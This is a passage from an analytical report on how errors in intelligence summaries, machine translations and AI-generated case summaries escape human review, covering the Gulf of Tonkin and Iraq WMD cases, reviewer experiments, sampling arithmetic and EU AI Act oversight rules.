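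The timing should also have raised doubts. The North Vietnamese had the first message ready to transmit about an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Someone had to write it and encrypt it by hand, and it had probably already passed through another station, so its author must have been writing at about the time the supposed battle began. NSA did not point this out in its translation, so readers in Washington relied on the translation's release time, which was after the battle.

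### Whether the translation changed the decision

President Lyndon Johnson had approved air strikes by 2 p.m., half an hour before the translation came out, so the translation can't explain his first decision. But the strikes had not begun, and the Pentagon was hearing from the Pacific that many of the reported contacts were doubtful. Shortly before 5 p.m., Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the military chiefs met to decide whether the attack had happened. Two of the five pieces of evidence they relied on came from the translation. American planes bombed North Vietnamese naval bases the next day, and Congress then passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which Johnson used as his legal authority for a much larger war.

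Hanyok finds it difficult to imagine the strikes without the intercepts. Louis Giles, NSA's policy director, disagrees in the agency's official rebuttal, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), quoting McNamara's 1968 Senate testimony that he would have gone ahead without the intercepts. McNamara was defending his own decision by then, so his testimony doesn't settle the question. The marines' alert probably had more effect than the translation. It reached the ships nearly two hours before their first radar contacts, and without it the crews might have blamed the weather for unsteady radar returns on a stormy night.

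### Who could have corrected the Tonkin reports

Only people who read Vietnamese could see that the translation was wrong, and NSA had few of them. Its crisis team had perhaps fewer than ten members working shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of its linguists had left language school only a year or two earlier. Some analysts were unsure whether the intercept described that night or the earlier battle. They linked it to that night because the time of interception matched, a decision Hanyok describes as a mental "coin toss". The published translation contained no sign of this doubt.

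Part of the doubt did reach the White House. Johnson wrote in his memoirs that the North Vietnamese had reported sacrificing "two comrades", and that experts had told him this could mean two boats or two men. Giles takes this as proof that NSA was open about the uncertainty, down to a single word. But under both readings, the message was a report on that night's battle. The more important question was whether it was about that night at all, and Hanyok found no sign that the analysts' doubts about this came up in Defense Department briefings.

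The summaries that followed made correction harder. NSA's third report after the incident included the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy" as further evidence of an attack. That sentence came from a San Miguel translation of an order about a possible future fight: "When you meet the enemy T333 must mobilize." An earlier summary described two "bombers" shadowing the destroyers, but the original was a North Vietnamese merchant ship's report of two propeller planes, probably American.

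The largest error was omitting most of the relevant reports. Hanyok counted 59 intelligence reports and translations from 3 to 6 August that had some bearing on the supposed attack. NSA's official chronology, finished in October 1964, used only six, all of which could suggest hostile plans. The other 53 included reports that the North Vietnamese navy was salvaging its boats, didn't know where the destroyers were, and had told its own vessels to stay away from them. When Senate committees investigated in 1968 and 1975, NSA gave them material from the chronology. Some senators remained skeptical, but they couldn't look up the omitted reports because they didn't know about them.

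Hanyok and Giles disagree about whether this was deliberate. Hanyok found no evidence of a conspiracy or White House pressure. He thinks that NSA staff believed in the attack and explained away whatever contradicted it, but that the later summaries were "deliberately skewed". Giles answers that the chronology was an internal history with a tiny circulation, and that the CIA, the military chiefs and others had received the individual reports at the time. That is a fair point about August 1964, but the senators depended on the chronology years later.

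Giles and Hanyok also disagree about what happened to the Vietnamese text, which would settle whether it referred to "comrades" or "ships". Giles suggests that NSA destroyed it under its ordinary rules for raw material. Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, replies that the missing papers were finished, numbered products, including the attachments with the Vietnamese text, and that similar attachments to other reports survive. He also quotes a December 1967 memo in which the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that the original intercepts were still in storage. Hanyok's argument is stronger, though a missing file doesn't prove that anyone removed it on purpose.

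Six weeks later, on 18 September, two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts in the same waters and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. A search found no debris, and Johnson ordered no retaliation. When San Miguel sent an alert two days later that North Vietnam was about to attack the patrol, NSA corrected it, noting that the message behind it could equally refer to South Vietnamese raiders. On 4 August, by contrast, the agency had held two conflicting translations of the supposed attack order and had not warned anyone that the first might be wrong.

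### How doubts about Iraq's weapons disappeared

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies finished a classified National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment, of Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The 90-page document began with a summary called the key judgments. That month, the government also released a shorter public white paper, with key judgments adapted from the classified ones. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear program.

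The estimate was wrong before anyone summarized it, and the summary left out many of the signs that it might be wrong. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the estimate with the summary.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
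| Biological weapons | "We judge" that Iraq has some agents | Iraq has some agents, which it could use "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
| Aluminum tubes | The Department of Energy thinks they are probably not for the nuclear program | "Some" specialists think they are probably for conventional weapons |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence disagrees that their main purpose is chemical or biological attack | "Most analysts" think a drone is probably meant for biological attack |

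The stockpile is the clearest example. In the classified sentence, the agencies first admitted that they knew little, so readers could discount the numbers. The white paper kept "probably" but dropped the admission that explained it. It also replaced the range of 100 to 500 tons with a single figure, which sounds more like a measurement.

The official in charge of the white paper gave the Senate committee an innocent explanation for the missing "we judge". Nobody had decided which agency, if any, would sign the paper, so he told his staff to avoid "we" because it would have referred to no one. He thought the heading "key judgments" made clear that everything below it was an assessment. His staff could have kept the doubt without the pronoun. A 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and used the phrases "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably" to express uncertainty.

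Officials also hid the names of the dissenting agencies because they feared that if the public paper said an American agency thought the tubes were for rockets, Iraq would learn that this was a believable cover story. But readers needed the names to judge how much weight a dissent deserved. The Department of Energy had the government's nuclear experts, and the Air Force had the main responsibility for analyzing drones. After the war, investigators concluded that the tubes were best explained as parts for 81-millimeter rockets.

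The word "most" was misleading even in the classified version. Four agencies backed the nuclear explanation of the tubes, but two of them, NSA and the agency that analyzed satellite images, did not weigh every kind of evidence. Of the four agencies that did, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency backed the nuclear explanation, and the Energy and State Departments disagreed.

The WMD Commission (2005), a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found a deeper problem in the estimate's claim that most agencies believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Its *Case Study* on Iraq explains that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but thought Iraq's other activities were enough to support the conclusion. A summary that reports only how many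 agencies agreed leaves out that there was no case for a revived program if the Energy Department was right about the tubes and the CIA was right that the other evidence was not enough.

The commission also thought the estimate's length encouraged officials to rely on the key judgments, which had fewer caveats than the full text. The president's daily brief, a separate set of short articles he receives each morning, had less room to express doubt. In the articles it was allowed to see, the commission found headlines more alarming than the text beneath them, and claims that were credited to several sources but rested mostly on one. Repetition made this worse, because successive articles based on the same source looked like growing confirmation. The White House refused to show the Senate committee any of these articles.

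The officials who produced the white paper also had the classified estimate, and they judged the changes harmless because they already knew how uncertain the judgments were. The public had only the white paper. Congress received the classified estimate a few days before voting to authorize force and could have compared the two. Nobody can say how many votes the missing caveats would have changed, and even a faithful summary would have repeated the estimate's false conclusions.

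### Curveball's reports

The estimate's most alarming claim about biological weapons was that Iraq made them in mobile factories. That claim came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, interviewed him from January 2000 to September 2001 and would not let American officers question him.

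Curveball's words passed through several languages on the way to Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' 2005 investigation *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. The Germans usually questioned him in Arabic through a translator, but he sometimes spoke English and began to mix in German as he learned it. The BND wrote summaries in German. A Defense Intelligence Agency team in Munich translated these into English and wrote its own summaries. Those went to the agency's office in Virginia and then, as 95 reports, to the CIA's weapons analysts. The analysts also studied detailed drawings that CIA artists had made from his rough sketches.

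German officials told the newspaper that the claims grew stronger as they were passed on. Curveball said he had visited one site, but President George W. Bush announced that "first-hand witnesses" had described at least seven mobile factories. Curveball had heard rumors of a fatal accident with germ weapons, but Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations in February 2003 that an eyewitness had been "at the site" when it happened. Curveball had spoken only of a liquid slurry unsuitable for bombs or warheads, but the British did not get that information and assumed that the trucks could make weapons-grade germs.

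The officials spoke anonymously after the war had gone wrong, and they had reason to blame the Americans. The head of Britain's inquiry said their own service was responsible for the British omission, and in December 2002 that service had agreed that Washington could use Curveball's information in public. The error began with Curveball, who made the story up, so even a faithful translation would have been false. But successive summaries removed details that might have exposed him, such as how little he claimed to have seen.

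Each group of reviewers could check only part of the story, and each thought that someone else was checking the rest. The Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence service, which distributed the reports, saw itself as a "conduit" and left it to analysts to decide whether the source was truthful. CIA analysts could test whether his trucks would work and whether his account was consistent, but without a transcript they could not check whether an odd phrase was his or a translator's. When satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks took, the analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary one to deceive them.

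Only one American met Curveball before the war, a doctor who visited in May 2000 to take a blood sample. The Germans had said that Curveball spoke no English, but the doctor noticed that his English was excellent and that he seemed to have a bad hangover. CIA supervisors received the doctor's concern about Curveball's reliability by email on 4 February 2003, the day before Powell's speech.

The WMD Commission concluded that criticism of Curveball also became less pointed when it was written down and as it rose through the CIA. In the fall of 2002, a German intelligence officer told Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's operations in Europe, that Curveball was "crazy" and probably a fabricator. In December, one of Drumheller's staff wrote in an email that Curveball might have been "embellishing, a bit". She argued strongly against him at a meeting the next day, but the assistant who summarized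 the meeting wrote that intelligence agencies had judged him credible after "an exhaustive review". The assistant mentioned "legitimate questions" further down in the memo.

Powell never heard the doubts. The CIA's director, George Tenet, and his deputy, John McLaughlin, told the commission that nobody had warned them that Curveball might be a fabricator, but Drumheller disputes this. The CIA did not withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004, after the Germans let its officers question him.

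### Rules for sources and doubt

One of the failures was in record-keeping. In May 2002, the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice that another Iraqi source on mobile factories was a fabricator, but it did not recall his original report. Analysts used the report again from July, and it went into the October estimate. Analysts also often couldn't tell whether several CIA reports came from one person or several. In September 2004, the CIA introduced fuller descriptions of its sources. The council that writes the estimates began to require agencies to check the reliability of the sources they had supplied. The commission thought it was too early to tell whether these changes would work.

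While the commission was still at work, Congress passed a law reorganizing American intelligence under a new director. The director's office then turned the lessons of Iraq into two general rules. Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider other explanations. Its current version also assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely", which means 55% to 80%. Directive 206 requires analytic reports to list their sources so that readers with the right clearance can look them up.

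If these rules had applied in 2002, it would have been much harder to present a single source as several. In 1964, references would have led readers of NSA's summaries to two separate San Miguel reports and the word "comrades". But according to Hanyok, NSA's summaries of this kind were already supposed to cite their sources, and the ones on the Gulf of Tonkin didn't. Directive 206 therefore helps only if it is enforced. It also covers analysts' reports but not the translations they rely on, and a reference to a Vietnamese text is of little use to someone who can't read Vietnamese.

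There is little evidence that the directives improve intelligence, partly because the reports are secret. In a 2019 experiment, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people use a scoring guide based on Directive 203 to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters disagreed too much to be reliable, but averages across groups of at least three were fairly consistent. This is evidence that a panel can apply the standards, but not that reports meeting them are more often right. The standards also don't make anyone change their mind. The CIA analysts who believed Curveball had already seen many of the warnings about him and trusted him anyway.

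American agencies now use AI for some of this work. In 2024, the Associated Press reported that thousands of analysts were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of public and commercially available information. In 2025, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, said it had begun to distribute AI-generated products that no human hands had touched. References in an AI summary could help an analyst notice that five reports share one source, which the people who handled Curveball's reports failed to do. References are less help when the summary omits a report, as NSA's chronology omitted 53.

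## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch the errors

Experiments can measure how often reviewers miss errors, unlike famous failures such as the Gulf of Tonkin translation, because the researchers know beforehand which texts are wrong and can count how many each reviewer accepts. The results depend mostly on what the reviewer can read. A trooper with a translation app, a professional translator and a caseworker with an AI summary may all provide human review, but they can check the output against very different evidence.

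### Reviewers who can read only one of the texts

A doctor writing instructions for a patient who reads only Chinese, like a trooper using a translation app, knows what the original means but can't read the translation. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested two aids for judging translations on 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors saw 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions with Google's Chinese translations. For each, they decided whether they would give the translation to the patient and rated their confidence. They did this first without help, then again with one of the aids: 30 doctors used a quality estimation label showing how much of the meaning the translation kept, according to a COMET model, and 35 used a back-translation into English. Three bilingual doctors had already judged which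 translations were adequate and how dangerous the others were.

The labels helped more overall. On the study's main score, which rewards confident right answers and penalizes confident wrong ones, the average rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with labels. With back-translations it went from 7.9 to 8.6, a difference that could easily be chance. But back-translation worked better for the most dangerous errors. One sentence told a patient how much of two antibiotics to take and how often, and the bilingual doctors rated the Chinese translation as highly risky. Of the doctors who saw the back-translation, 94% withheld the Chinese translation, compared with 53% of those who saw the label. For a sentence about surgeons draining a knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. The labels were misleading partly because the software gave its best rating to two of the nine translations that could cause moderate or worse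 harm.

Back-translation also made the doctors more suspicious of good translations. In a government office, a false alarm usually leads to a call to an interpreter, which is a minor burden compared with a wrongly refused claim. But the doctors preferred the labels, rating their confidence in using them at work at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 in the back-translation group. If an agency asked its staff which aid to use, it would probably choose the labels, even though they miss more of the dangerous errors.

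Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested four aids for judging translations and analyzed the answers of 72 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each participant saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, and judged each translation first without help and then again with one of the aids. Ten translations were safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbor, and ten needed a bilingual reviewer first, nearly all because of critical errors that the researchers had put in. The aids included highlights on suspect words in the Spanish, a language model's short comments on the translation, and a question table. For the table, software wrote questions about the English sentence and answered them twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation (the Spanish translated back into English), so a reader might see "mild"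 in one column and "severe" in the other.

| Aid | Bad translations caught | Good translations accepted | Judgments changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 73.3% | – |
| Error highlights | 54.6% | 75.3% | 10.0% |
| Explanations | 68.1% | 70.9% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 62.2% | 80.5% | 7.2% |
| Question table | 68.7% | 84.8% | 7.8% |

Without help, the participants let half of the bad translations through, and even with the best aid they let through almost a third. The highlights did little because learning that a Spanish word may be wrong is of little use to readers who can't understand it. Participants caught about as many bad translations with explanations as with question tables, but the explanations also led them to abandon more right answers than any other aid did. Only 18 people used each aid, so the differences between the better aids are uncertain. The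 explanations and questions came from Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, and a current model would probably write better ones.

*INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking translated farm machinery manuals, reviews the research on back-translation and notes that a bad translation can match the original exactly when translated back. For example, Persian uses the same pronoun, *u*, for "he" and "she". If a Persian speaker wrote "She reported me" and the software translated it as "He reported me", the back-translation would restore *u* and hide the error. *INVAR-Agri* also describes a study of 52 users in which back-translation made people more confident in their translations but did not improve the quality.

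The method also helps only people who can read the original, such as an officer typing a question or a caseworker sending a letter. If the Kansas trooper had seen his request to search come back as "Can I find the car", he might have rephrased it. But a caseworker reading an English translation of a Persian summons would get a back-translation in Persian. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that the method would not suit readers of the target language. An applicant who gave her statement in Persian could use a back-translation of the English in her file if the Home Office sent it to her.

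Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested people in the caseworker's position. They showed 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, four short Spanish messages with English translations, two of which contained errors, and asked which of two photographs matched each message. One of the faulty translations turned a message about stepping on letters and signs in many languages into "Write letters and signs of many languages". The correct photograph showed a decorated floor, but the English matched the other, which showed a wall of sticky notes.

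The 63 visitors with no Spanish did not notice any kind of error, even clumsy wording that native English speakers had spotted from the English alone. The 353 who knew some Spanish noticed clumsy wording but not changes of meaning. Only the 36 with high proficiency noticed both. In the study's statistical model, a misleading translation cut the odds of choosing the right photograph to about a ninth, but fluent Spanish speakers still chose as well as before. The type of error did not clearly affect people's confidence. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people without Spanish relied on bad translations because they could not check them, not because they believed them. After visitors lost points because of a misleading translation, they more often tried to compare the two texts, but this did not help those who did not know enough Spanish.

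These visitors had volunteered for a low-stakes game and might have tried harder if someone's freedom had depended on the answer, but trying harder doesn't help a person who can't read the source text. The result for people with some Spanish is also a reason for caution about the Israeli army's plan to teach its technical staff basic Arabic, because beginners may learn to notice clumsy sentences, but current software produces few of them.

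### Professional editors with both texts

Even professional bilingual reviewers miss some errors that they could in principle find. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares how translators and specialists in language technology corrected machine translations of specialized texts, a task called post-editing. Participants said wrong technical terms were generally more severe than errors of grammar, style or even faithfulness to the source text. The technology specialists' finished texts scored higher on average than the translators', and only the translators did worse when the machine draft was worse. Part of a reviewer's skill may be knowing how translation software tends to fail, which a certificate of fluency doesn't measure.

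In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether editors catch the errors that could change a decision, which an average score doesn't show. They planted 13 critical errors, such as a reversed number or an added "not", in machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. Of the 42 professionals who took part, 24 edited the texts, some with suspect words highlighted and some without. The groups with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the critical errors. This gain is modest, and only three people per language used each kind of highlight.

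Most editors who saw highlights said the marks didn't help them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Some called them distracting because they often marked correct words. Italian translators who saw highlights changed 12% to 16% of the text, compared with 5% for those who didn't, but Dutch translators who saw them changed less than those who didn't. An agency can't assume that highlights will make reviewers more careful in every language, so it would have to test them by planting known errors and counting the corrections.

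As machine translation becomes more fluent, reviewers may find its remaining errors harder to catch. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* found that students corrected a smaller share of the errors in Google's newer output than in its older output, although the work felt about as demanding. This is probably because the newer software makes more human-like errors. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) similarly found that human editors made fewer changes to human translations than to machine ones, perhaps because familiar patterns make mistakes harder to notice.

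Translating from scratch isn't clearly safer than correcting a machine draft. When the software company Autodesk tested both methods with 12 professional translators around 2010, the translations from scratch contained more errors. Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What’s the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, mixed human and machine translations in the same documents and asked professionals to correct them without knowing which was which. In one of the three language pairs, the machine's sentences took no more effort to correct than the human ones. Corrected machine drafts also outranked translations from scratch at this year's translation conference, although a language model did the judging. An editor who misses some of a good draft's errors can still produce a better text than a translator who makes new ones. The results could differ for Tigrinya or Dinka, where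 machine drafts are much worse.

### Readers of AI summaries

When the summary and the transcript are both in English, the reader faces no language barrier, so the main questions are whether the summary shapes the reader's judgment and whether the transcript can correct it. The best evidence comes from a shopping experiment in *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), in which 278 people read Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in varying order. Whichever source people read first anchored their opinion of the product. Reading the reviews could change an opinion formed from a summary, but not the reverse. Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones.

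If asylum caseworkers behave the same way, the order of reading matters. The Home Office intends its summaries partly to help caseworkers get to know a case, which means they read the summary first. They may still correct a false impression by then reading the transcript carefully, but skimming it may not be enough. Reading the transcript first would give better protection, although Wang and colleagues tested opinions formed in one sitting, and a caseworker may write the decision weeks later.

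The participants also said they preferred the reviews and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. This weakens the Home Office's evidence from interviews in which caseworkers said no summary had affected a decision.

Framing, meaning the choice of what to emphasize, can influence readers even when every statement is accurate. A summary that opens with an applicant's inconsistent dates, for example, would frame her case differently from one that opens with her detention. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on four public controversies, with or without an AI summary. Those who saw a summary moved toward its position in their attitudes, intentions and policy support. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) finds that several language models frame news more strongly than human summarizers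 do, even on science and public health.

The evidence about omissions is thinner. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested the effect of a language model leaving out information a user needs because it has stored the user's preference for brevity. A second language model acted as the reader and made a plan from each answer. Without any stored preference, 20% of the plans were harmful. The share rose to 23% with one version of the preference, and the other versions made no clear difference. The simulated reader did well because it could fill the gaps from general knowledge. A caseworker can't fill gaps in a case file this way, because general knowledge doesn't include facts such as Leila's father having pledged his house. The simulated reader also said in at least 86% of cases that it would check before acting, but real readers may say they will check more often than they do.

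None of these experiments tested whether links from a summary to the source text help reviewers catch errors. Wang and colleagues found that reading the source can correct a first impression, so links should help if people follow them. Links would make it much faster to check that Leila said "three men", but they would not reveal an omission such as the pledged house.

### Automation bias among officials

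Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes evidence of it in aviation, monitoring work and medical diagnosis, and adds that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In one experiment it cites, 2,784 people corrected a machine's labels. They were less likely to fix a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favorably. Checking a one-page summary against a 50-page transcript takes a lot of extra effort.

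People doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias than volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answers. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and where such experts did show it, the evidence was much weaker. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a similar difference between West Point cadets and members of the public in an identification task. When an AI system gave wrong advice on an easy item, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and attitudes to AI.

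People can also be selective about the advice they accept. In Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted, and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first study, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert. A second study, with 904 people, found the same, but participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. In a third study, 1,345 civil servants also followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, and the teacher's ethnicity did not affect whether they followed the prediction. That study took place shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped to accuse parents of benefit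 fraud, which may have made the civil servants more careful about discrimination.

*'Just like I thought'* also found selective agreement among Dutch police officers, who received recommendations from a realistic mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers like these would reject some bad advice, but they might accept a mistranslation that confirmed a suspicion. The officers who read "attack them" above a photograph of a bulldozer were already worried about bulldozer attacks. Similarly, a caseworker who doubts an applicant may not question a wrong date that contradicts her account.

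In most of these experiments, participants also had evidence besides the machine's output. The cadets could look at the item they had to identify, and the Dutch participants saw evidence against the prediction. An official who knows only English has just the translation, so even one with no automation bias could accept "July" where the original had October.

### What a second reviewer adds

Governments often respond to missed errors by adding another reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same errors. If *E* is the number of errors in the files, the number left after both reviews is:

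errors left = E × (1 − first reviewer's catch rate) × (1 − second reviewer's catch rate on the errors the first one missed)

Suppose 1,000 files contain 40 material errors and the first reviewer catches 80% of them, leaving eight. If the second reviewer also catches 80%, and the two miss errors independently, an average of 1.6 errors remain, or 4% of the original 40.

But the errors that remain after a competent review are usually the hard ones. Suppose the second reviewer, working alone, also catches 32 of the 40 errors, but the first reviewer had already caught 29 of them. The second review then catches only three new errors and leaves five, about three times as many as predicted by the calculation that assumes the reviewers' errors are independent. It cuts the material error rate from 0.8% of files to 0.5% and costs about as much as the first review.

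*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) found that two automatic checks missed many of the same errors in translations from Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist scripture. Each check could flag 20% of a set of 3,000 passages, which contained about 207 serious errors. One check, based on back-translation, caught 139 of these errors. The other, which looked for unusual source text and compared alternative translations, caught 147. Both caught 128 of the same errors, so together they caught 158 and missed about 49. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 20.

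Two reviewers may also miss the same errors because the second trusts the first. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* describes a study in which reviewers checked a mix of raw machine output and translations that professionals had already edited. The researchers expected the reviewers to change the raw output more, but they didn't. Tamchyna, who commented on the findings for the article, suspected that the reviewers had expected the translations to be correct. An agency could reduce this effect by not telling reviewers whether anyone has checked a file. It could also give the second reviewer different evidence, such as the audio recording when the first worked from the transcript.

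A reviewer who catches 80% of errors also does better than the English speakers who judged Spanish translations, who caught 69% of the bad ones with the best aid. At their unaided rate, 20 of the 40 errors would remain after the first review. A second reader with the same limits would probably miss many of the same ones.

### How large a dip sample has to be

A dip sample can show how many errors get past the reviewers, if it is large enough. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a random sample needs this many files:

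n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0004, or about 460 files. The result would be a range of roughly 3% to 7%, precise enough for an agency to tell whether it has a serious problem.

For an error rate of 0.5%, ten times lower, a margin of two points is too wide because it is four times the rate itself. The first step is to find out whether such errors occur at all. The chance that a sample of *n* files contains none is 0.995^n. With 460 files, that chance is about 10%, so about one agency in ten would find no errors and might conclude that its process was safe. With 203 files, the size of the Home Office's live check of its summaries, the chance is 36%. An agency needs about 600 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and about 4,800 to estimate the rate to within 0.2 points, the same relative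 precision as in the first calculation.

| Aim | Files needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a 5% rate to within 2 points | About 460 |
| Have a 95% chance of finding at least one error at a rate of 0.5% | About 600 |
| Estimate a 0.5% rate to within 0.2 points | About 4,800 |

These figures assume that the checkers find every error in the files they sample. If they find only 80%, a true rate of 5% will look like 4%, and the agency will need about 750 files instead of 600 to be fairly sure of finding one of the rarer errors. The agency can measure what share of errors its checkers find by planting known errors in some of the files, as Sarti and colleagues did, and then correct its estimate of the error rate.

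An overall sample can also miss a problem that affects one language. If Tigrinya speakers make up 2% of cases, a random sample of 460 files will include only about nine of theirs. Even if a quarter of Tigrinya files contained a material error, this would add only half a percentage point to the overall rate, well within the two-point margin. To estimate the Tigrinya rate as precisely as the overall rate, the agency would need to draw several hundred Tigrinya speakers' files and have someone who reads Tigrinya check them against the originals.

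## Rules that require human review

Checking several hundred Tigrinya files against the originals costs money, and an agency might not do it unless a rule requires it. The European Union, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom all have rules about AI in official decisions. How far these rules protect a person like Leila depends on what triggers them, who must review the output, whether that reviewer must read the source language, and whether the agency must notify the affected person and publish error rates.

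These rules cover the government's own tools, not the app that Leila's cousin used on her police summons. They also leave out most military work. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, and the American budget office's memo excludes national security systems, so neither would cover a program like the one that misinterpreted an Arabic word for "payment" as a weapon part.

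### High-risk systems in the European Union

The 2024 AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, most of which it lists in Annex III. One entry covers AI that helps authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "assistance" broadly to include early steps, such as analyzing what an applicant said in an interview, even if a person makes the final decision.

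The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it and stay aware of automation bias. The authority using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act doesn't mention knowledge of the source language. A caseworker who reads no Persian could take a course on automation bias, stay alert and still accept "15 July" as the date of the summons. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on developers and does not adequately address two causes of the bias, a system's design and the context in which people use it. In translation, the context is often the main problem, because the official can read only one of the two texts.

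Authorities that use a high-risk system to help make decisions about people must tell them so, but the public will not see error rates. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, which lists what goes into the EU's database of AI systems, leaves out the instructions for migration and asylum systems. Those systems also go in a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see.

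### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Much of the software that translates and summarizes asylum files may not have to meet these duties. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system on the list if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or performs a task that is only "preparatory" to an assessment. Recital 53, a passage in the Act's introduction that helps to interpret it, explains that preparatory tasks have very little effect on the assessment that follows. *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, on ai-act-law.eu, includes "AI systems used for translation of initial documents" among these tasks.

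The Commission's draft goes further and exempts systems that transcribe interviews, translate the transcripts or write neutral summaries for the file. Its examples show where it draws the line:

| Exempt | Still high-risk |
|---|---|
| Translating an interview transcript | Inferring an applicant's region of origin from recorded speech |
| Writing a neutral summary of an interview | Assessing the applicant's credibility from the interview |
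| Marking word-for-word differences between two statements | Judging whether the differences matter |
| Sorting documents into fixed folders | Labeling documents "useful" or "less useful" |

If a system is exempt, the high-risk duties don't apply to its developer or the authority that uses it. The authority doesn't have to appoint trained overseers or tell applicants about the tool. A general duty to promote staff knowledge of AI still applies, but under the July 2026 amendments it doesn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

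The developer decides whether its own system qualifies, and must write down its reasons and register the system. For migration and asylum systems, the entry also goes in the non-public section, and under the European Commission's *Article 49* it doesn't show which of the four conditions the developer relied on. Regulators can ask for the written assessment, reclassify the system and fine a developer that misclassified it to avoid the rules. An applicant's lawyer has no comparable way to find out that the tool exists.

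A system that profiles people is always high-risk, and a combination of tools that together influence a decision is high-risk even if each tool would be exempt alone. A translator built into an assistant that flags inconsistencies in an applicant's story would therefore lose its exemption. Requiring a person to review the output isn't enough to gain the exemption. The Commission is stricter on this point than British and Canadian officials, who defend their summary tools mainly by pointing out that a person makes the decision.

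The draft is harder to apply to summaries than to filing software. A program that sorts a case file is exempt only if it doesn't rank documents by importance or omit any. A summary does both with the applicant's statements, since its purpose is to keep only the important ones. The word "neutral" doesn't resolve this, because a summary of Leila's interview would look neutral even if it left out her father's pledge of his house.

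Fabrication raises a similar difficulty, because a tool loses the exemption if it goes beyond its task by "introducing elements not contained in the applicant's statements". Every current language model sometimes does this by mistake. If mistakes count, hardly any summary tool qualifies for the exemption. But they may not count, since classification depends on what the developer intends the system to do, and no developer intends it to invent facts. The draft doesn't set an error rate at which a tool would stop being preparatory.

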